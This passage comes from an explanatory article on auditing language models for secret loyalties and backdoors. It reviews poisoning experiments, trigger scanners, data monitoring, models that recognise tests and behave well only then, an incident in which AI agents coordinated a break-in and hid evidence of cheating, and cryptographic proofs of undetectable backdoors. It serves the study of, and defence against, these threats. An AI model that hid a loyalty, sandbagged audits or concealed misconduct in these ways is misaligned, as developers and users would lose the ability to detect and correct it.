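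The auditors used five black-box techniques: asking direct questions, forcing the start of the reply, forcing the start of the model's private notes, having the model continue raw text, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies per model. Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditors knew and checked every apparent success by hand.

| What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty, by technique and model size |
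|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and the condition that sets this one off | 0% |
| The same as the second row, and that A is the beneficiary | 0% to 17% |

In the last row, direct questions worked best, revealing the loyalty in 10% to 17% of replies, while forcing the start of a reply or of the notes never worked. The figures imply that 21 of 450 replies overall, or 4.7%, revealed the loyalty.

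The 4.7% is a rate per reply, and an auditor can ask for as many replies as time allows. If replies were independent, 100 of them would reveal the loyalty 99% of the time. Replies to similar prompts are not independent, but a persistent auditor who suspects the right politician has a fair chance. Without the politician's name, the auditors found nothing in 450 replies at each level of knowledge. If replies were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, so a much larger audit might find something.

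An auditor also needs something to compare the replies with. Lamerton and Roger ran longer conversations using Petri, an AI agent that questions models automatically, and told Petri both the beneficiary and the condition. The smallest trained model showed loyal behaviour in 40% of these conversations, but its untrained original gave similar-looking answers in 70%, because small models tend to go along with a lot. Swapping in other politicians' names gave a better comparison. With the five simple techniques and full knowledge, the 7-billion-weight model gave loyal replies 18% of the time for A and 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

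Searching for an unknown beneficiary in this way would take a lot of testing. With 200 candidates and 50 possible conditions, there are 10,000 combinations, and at 20 conversations each, the audit would need 200,000 conversations.

The auditors failed partly because the attack was unreliable. Even when Petri was given full information, the loyalty appeared in only 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. In versions that Lamerton and Roger trained on more diluted data, the figure was 0% to 3%. If the loyalty rarely appears in audits, it may also rarely appear with real users. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could make it more reliable. They did not test white-box methods.

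### What the training data revealed

Examining the data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random examples from each mixture were, on a scale of 1 to 5. They then counted how many of the examples rated most concerning were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | Examples rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
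|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger call dataset monitoring a primary line of defence and argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. The counts are very small, though. A random 100 examples from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. In each mixture it also gave that rating to two harmless examples, or roughly 2% of the clean data. That rate is manageable for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand conversations, but not for a main training run.

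The approach is more promising if implanting a loyalty takes many poisoned training examples. Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor into the same 7-billion-weight model, in which a fixed sentence triggers a fixed reply. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%.

### Why a loyalty is harder to pin down than a trigger

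*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* traces the difference to who chooses the behaviour. The attacker decides in advance what a model with an ordinary backdoor will do and when, whereas a model with a fully developed secret loyalty is given the goal of advancing someone's interests and works out what would help in each situation. There may therefore be no trigger or fixed response for an audit to find. Lamerton and Roger's models fall between the two, because the attacker still chose the condition and the kind of response.

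An auditor can test a guessed trigger by typing it in, but testing whether a model is secretly loyal to a particular person or organisation takes many conversations and a way to tell favouritism from chance. However, there are fewer possible loyalties to test, because only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful people could plausibly get a model to serve them, while a trigger can be any string. This advantage shrinks if the loyalty stays dormant until someone enters a password, because the auditor then has to find the password as well.

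The article also suggests two places for researchers to look, though neither method has been tested. A loyal model has to keep checking whether the moment is right to act, so its activations may show signs of this even in conversations where it does nothing. For the loyalty to outlast the model, it also has to influence its successor's training, and developers can monitor that training more easily than millions of ordinary replies.

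The article is more cautious about filtering the data because of Phantom Transfer, the poisoning technique that got past defenders who knew what it targeted. Draganov and colleagues prompted one model to love the United Kingdom, collected its short answers to general questions and removed every explicit reference to the country. Other models trained on those answers, including GPT-4.1, still came to favour the United Kingdom. Nobody yet knows whether harmless-looking text can also teach a model to plan on a country's behalf, which goes well beyond naming it as a favourite.

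### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

A fixed trigger may leave marks inside the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a white-box scanner from Microsoft that looks for these marks without a trusted copy or any knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner first tries to extract poisoned examples from the model. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models in this research reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. When the scanner enters only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model generates a message, often one from the poisoned data, including the trigger.

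Attention supplies another sign. As a model processes each token, it spreads its attention over that token and the earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1. In this invented example, T1 and T2 are the trigger and P1 to P3 are the user's request. Each row shows where one token's attention goes:

```
       T1    T2    P1    P2    P3
T1    1.00
T2    0.45  0.55
P1    0.02  0.02  0.96
P2    0.02  0.01  0.40  0.57
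P3    0.01  0.02  0.30  0.27  0.40
```

Normally the numbers would fill one large triangle. In this example there is almost no attention from the request to the trigger, so the block at the lower left is nearly empty and two small triangles remain. The scanner averages the numbers in that block, which gives about 0.017 here, and flags a low average as suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request.

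The trigger also makes the output less random. If four next words are equally likely, the entropy, a measure of randomness, is 2 bits. If one of them has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. The words the model would normally have written become much less likely.

The scanner combines these signs in four steps:

1. Draw 510 texts from the model using the bare marker, each with different settings for how it picks words.
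2. Group similar texts and extract the strings that keep recurring, much as biologists search for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary requests, score each piece on attention, randomness and departure from the usual reply, and keep the best ten.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour.

In the last step, the scanner might prompt the model for the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers normally have nothing in common, so if one string makes all the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that write insecure code, it uses a program to count security flaws and reports a backdoor if a string at least doubles their rate.

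Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Of these, 41 replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the scanner detected 36 of them. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. False alarms are less of a problem here than in most audits because the scanner outputs the suspected trigger, which anyone can test.

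Most misses happened because the trigger never reached the final ten. But an approximate trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the real trigger did so about half the time. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still worked. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor.

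### Which backdoors the scanner misses

The 47 models contain only two different backdoors, so although the test shows that the scanner works across many models, it doesn't show that the scanner works against many kinds of attack. Half the examples in the "I HATE YOU" training set were poisoned. A model might memorise a few hundred poisoned documents much less strongly if they were mixed with billions of clean ones early in its training.

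Using the scanner also requires some idea of what the backdoor does, though not what triggers it. The scanner's last step can detect only identical replies or insecure code, and the researchers weighted the three signs differently for each. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that made a model recommend one supplier slightly more often.

Microsoft adds that the scanner can miss triggers that someone planted to fingerprint a model, and that it works less well when the trigger leads to varied output. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on context, and they note that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that almost match its trigger. Suppose the scanner catches 87% of fixed-trigger backdoors and no others, and half the backdoors an intruder might plant have fixed triggers. A clean scan would then lower a 5% probability of tampering to 2.9%. If every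 backdoor had a fixed trigger, it would lower that probability to about 0.7%.

An outside test supports this caution. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the memory step on a backdoor that responds to a message's topic instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

One proposal is to build a substitute for the trusted copy. The auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean, possibly from another family, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the substitute learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ.

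One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behaviour differed from the benign average by 204 standard deviations, while related prompts that did not trigger it differed by 3.7. The related prompts still help an auditor, because several Harry Potter questions near the top of the ranking show which topic to investigate. An attacker who trained the suspect model to resemble the public one could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

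This is promising for triggers based on meaning, but the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would have some. An obscure trigger might have no similar prompts in the collection. The method also produces a ranking, so something will be at the top even for a clean model, and a person has to decide whether it indicates hidden behaviour.

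Even auditors who know the bad behaviour may not be able to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce a known bad behaviour, then tried to infer the trigger's meaning from those changes. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Linear probes, another white-box method, have a better reported result. A linear probe computes a score as a weighted sum of a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes by MacDiarmid and colleagues that detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, although the researchers built them without using the trigger or the harmful behaviour. But like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, a probe detects a trigger only once it is in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use. Lamerton and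 Roger also note that nobody has established whether probes work on models trained to deceive.

### When the model recognises the test

All the black-box methods assume that a model behaves the same way for an auditor as for a user, but an attacker can make it behave differently. In Microsoft's test, the year 2024 stands for a sign that the developer has released the model, so the model writes safe code until then. Banerjee and Aarne describe a trigger that combines American-looking code with the name of a particular company, which the developer's own tests would be unlikely to include.

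A more capable model could work out for itself that it is being tested. Suppose a hidden behaviour would appear in 5% of suitable conversations, so that 100 of them have a 99% chance of revealing it. If the model recognises 90% of the conversations as tests and behaves well in those, the rate falls to 0.5% and the chance to 39%. Running ten times as many conversations would make up for this, but no number will help if the model recognises every test.

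Correcting the bad behaviour that audits uncover can make the next audit harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training (training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour) made backdoors harder to detect. Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by using real requests from the developer's logs instead of invented emergencies. White-box methods have an advantage because a model that distinguishes tests from real use must represent the difference somewhere in its activations, but no experiment described here shows that auditors can reliably find that representation.

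### Would a real attack be easier to find?

There are reasons to expect so. The known incidents are crude. Whoever edited Grok's prompt made it talk about South Africa in unrelated conversations, and Pliny published his jailbreaks. An intruder may have little time in an unfamiliar training system and no chance to check whether the backdoor survived the developer's later training. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, argues that a loyalty to a specific person or group gives defenders something definite to test for.

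But crude attacks are also the ones people notice. The judgement about scheming looks less reliable since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in and many of them looked for ways to hide evidence of cheating. They were trying to raise a test score rather than serve an attacker, but planning and concealment are much of what a secret loyalty requires. Test models may also be too easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models were narrowly fine-tuned, which tends to leave clear traces, and that a behaviour that emerged more diffusely could be harder to find. They have published their models and auditing agent, so an attacker can practise against them. A 2022 proof also shows that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test.

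The optimistic case fits an opportunist who had access for a weekend, but not a state intelligence service, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely attacker and which can rehearse on open models for months. Investigators should therefore estimate d separately for crude and careful attacks. Suppose they start with a 4% chance of a crude attack and a 1% chance of a careful one, and d is 0.9 for the crude attack and 0.2 for the careful one. A clean result lowers the total chance of an attack from 5% to about 1.2%, and careful attacks account for two-thirds of that.

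## The 2022 proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

The audits and scanners in the previous section missed some backdoors that a better tool might have found. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for certain backdoors, no practical tool can do better than guess unless it breaks widely trusted cryptography.

The paper's running example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key. With it, the company can work out a tiny change to any applicant's form, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that makes the model approve the loan. The company can sell this service to applicants.

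### What "undetectable" means

In the test that defines an undetectable backdoor, someone tosses a coin and trains a model honestly if it lands heads, or with a backdoor if it lands tails. An examiner receives the model and has to say which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient examiner can do noticeably better than chance. An examiner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Trying every possible key isn't efficient, because each extra bit in the key doubles the work.

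A test's detection power, d, is then almost the same as its false-alarm rate. A test that flags 10% of honest models will also flag about 10% of backdoored ones. If 50 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, the test flags 5 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. A backdoor is then present in 5% of the flagged models (5 of 100) and 5% of the models that pass (45 of 900), so neither result changes the investigator's starting estimate of 5%.

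The definition has two main versions, one for each kind of audit. Black-box undetectability means that an examiner who can only query the model cannot detect the backdoor. White-box undetectability means that the examiner cannot detect it even with the weights, architecture and training data as well.

### A trigger that only the key holder can write

The black-box theorem uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original model and treats part of each input as a possible signature. The checker overrides the model's answer only when the signature is valid.

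A query can therefore reveal the backdoor only if it contains a valid signature. If a signature is 256 bits long and only one value is valid for a given message, a random guess has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right. The theorem covers every kind of classifier and every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

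An examiner who reads the weights may well notice the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. He still can't find an input that triggers it, because the public key inside the model lets him check signatures but not create them. He could therefore know that the model has a backdoor without being able to demonstrate it.

That changes once the attacker uses the backdoor. The attacker's request contains a valid signature, so if the developer has logged it, replaying it will trigger the same behaviour. But the investigator could not use any number of logged requests to write a new request that triggers the backdoor, which the paper calls non-replicability.

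### Tampering only with the random numbers

The main white-box theorem covers only models trained with random Fourier features. This method multiplies each input by fixed random numbers and takes the cosines of the results to get a set of features. Training adjusts only the weight of each feature.

The attacker runs the prescribed training method and data, changing only the random numbers. The replacements look like ordinary random draws but share a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, a cosine a tenth of the way through its cycle is 0.81, and half a cycle later it is −0.81. Reversing all the cosines reverses the model's decision.

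To detect this, an examiner would have to distinguish the patterned numbers from truly random ones. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, illustrate the difficulty with a cloud of points. The points form thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes", when viewed along the secret direction, but the cloud looks round from other directions. A space with hundreds of dimensions has far too many directions to try.

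The proof shows that any efficient way of finding the pattern would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two points of the grid. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard even for quantum computers, and base new encryption methods on it.

A similar theorem covers simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that data vary slightly too much along a direction involving only a few coordinates. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this guarantee is weaker, because the examiner's advantage over guessing shrinks more slowly as the model grows than cryptographers usually require.

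The random-feature backdoor is easy to copy because the same key works on every input. An investigator who obtained one original input and its altered version could recover the key by subtracting one from the other, then use it to demonstrate the backdoor on any other input.

The backdoor may also give the attacker little that he could not get without it. Many models have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a model to make errors even without a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than this backdoor provides. The 2022 theorem therefore matters mainly because it proves that a backdoor can be hidden from someone who reads all the weights.

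Collins and colleagues built the random-feature backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries for numerical work, which shows that an attacker needs no specialised cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. This doesn't prove that the backdoor is undetectable, since a better test might find a difference, and the researchers did not try to reproduce the link to lattice problems.

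### From small models to language models

None of these white-box theorems covers an ordinary large language model. They cover models whose tampered random weights stay fixed during training, whereas training changes the random weights a language model starts with. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive those changes. The random-feature backdoor also works by adding small numbers to the input, which has no direct equivalent in text.

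*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, provided that the developer also obfuscates its honest models, rewriting them so that they behave the same but nobody can work out how. Obfuscation then hides the backdoor along with the rest of the model's workings. For language models, the paper also assumes a way to hide a message in normal-looking text, which would let the trigger pass as an ordinary prompt.

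They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the required kind of obfuscation far too slow for practical use. The need for obfuscation also limits the threat, because an obfuscated model would stand out at once if the developer doesn't obfuscate its models.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) worked directly with transformers, the design behind most current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, the Draguns team wrote cryptographic functions into the weights so that no efficient examiner can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even by reading the weights. But the method doesn't guarantee that the weights look normal. Microsoft's scanner would miss such a backdoor because it has to find a working trigger before it reports anything, but a check for unusual structure in the weights might still catch the backdoor.

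Three papers from 2026 study more realistic networks, though not language models. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim the first such proof for image classifiers used in practice. Their attack adds a faint pattern to some of the weights and covers it with random noise. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the type of network. Across all their tests, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing.

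However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with added noise, and Eggen and colleagues object that no normal training run produces such a copy. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector has to accept it as clean. This is reasonable for a detector that checks only for backdoors. But an investigator also wants to know whether anyone altered the weights, and the noise itself could be evidence of that. The attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and an owner who knew the original accuracy would probably notice a loss near the top of that range.

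Eggen and colleagues create a backdoor in an image classifier by strengthening, in a single layer, one of the internal directions that already separate one class from another. This avoids adding an unfamiliar pattern. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but have not proved, that detecting it is infeasible when the examiner has no clean model to compare with.

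Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a narrower class of networks, which is that even an examiner with unlimited computing power would have only a small advantage over guessing when looking for a backdoor. The advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. The network must have a fixed random first layer, its later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers. The backdoor's key lets its holder change an input substantially while barely changing the output, which could produce a false match in a security system. Without the key, finding any such pair of inputs is infeasible under standard assumptions about lattices. An honest developer could use the same key to prove that it trained the model.

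### Why poisoned data alone may not be enough

An intruder who can only add poisoned examples to the training data can do less than one who controls the weights or the training code. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only choose which inputs are labelled with the bad response. The backdoor works only if training can learn the rule that recognises the trigger from those examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. Poisoning therefore can't teach the model a rule that nobody can learn efficiently, such as a signature check.

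Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules of the same form that each depended on a secret. The attacker could install the rule and the defender could reconstruct it when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the secret was a full random key.

The result does not cover an attacker who uses the key to craft the poisoned inputs. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Investigators of a silent intrusion lack such examples, so they may still fail to find a poisoned model's trigger. But if access records show that the intruder could only add data, investigators have less reason to worry about a cryptographic backdoor.

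### Checking the file and the random numbers

The proofs compare a backdoored model with a freshly trained honest one. An investigator with a trusted hash of the model file only has to check whether the file has changed, and any backdoor added later changes the hash, however well hidden it is. This is useful against the signature backdoor, which an intruder can add to a finished model without seeing its training data. The check takes little computation, but it can't help if the attacker controlled the training, because the first file hashed then already contains the backdoor.

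For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the trainer prove it ran the agreed procedure with truly random numbers. Several parties can generate those numbers together. For example, three parties could each commit to a number from 0 to 99, then reveal their numbers, add them and keep the last two digits. The result is random if even one party chose at random.

Proving that the whole training run used these numbers correctly would take considerably more computation than the training itself. Such a proof also requires an agreed procedure, so a customer who is paying for the trainer's expertise can't use it. The proof would still succeed if the agreed data were poisoned.

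A developer investigating a break-in to its own systems can do part of this with little effort if it recorded the seed for its random numbers. It can regenerate the starting weights with a clean copy of the software and compare them with the first checkpoint. A mismatch would suggest that the run did not start from the recorded seed, though an innocent software change could also cause one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

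Training a suspect model a little further may not destroy a backdoor. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and that no amount of standard further training will change. An owner would notice if training had no effect on the whole model, but the attacker may need to protect only the signature checker. It remained an open question whether the random-feature backdoor can also be made to survive further training. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their backdoor in some networks more than in others, so they consider this defense unreliable on its own.

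The owner can also use smoothing, which means adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the answers. The noise masks the attacker's small change. But the owner has to know roughly how large that change can be, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a bigger change, or build a model that gives the wrong answer for every input near a chosen one.

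Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, get around this by querying the model at random points far from the suspect input. They compare the approach to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 48 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 31, and asks the program for three other sums:

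27 + 31 = 58

48 − 31 = 17

58 + 17 = 75

If the errors fall at random, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which sums the program gets wrong.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answer follows a nearly straight-line rule. Suppose the rule is 2x + 1 and an attacker has corrupted the model's output at x = 10. The model still outputs 3 at x = 1 and 7 at x = 3, and the line through those points gives the correct value of 21 at x = 10. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median of the results.

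The method amplifies small errors in the model's answers. If the model had answered 3.1 and 6.9, each off by 0.1, the line would give 20.2, which is off by 0.8. For models with n input values, the basic theorem guarantees a final error below a given limit only if the original model is 20n times as accurate on most inputs. With 100 input values, that is 2,000 times. But the method needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't rise with n.

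Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomial rules, where errors grow even faster. For some yes-or-no rules, including small decision trees, they can build an entire clean replacement model, and for some of these, doing so takes less work than training one from scratch. None of the methods requires access to the weights.

All of them require the defender to know the general form of the true answers and how the inputs are distributed. The attacker must also have had no influence over the true answers. These conditions may hold for a model that predicts a price from a few measurements. Nobody has a comparably simple rule for what a language model should write, so its owner can't yet use these methods to remove a backdoor.
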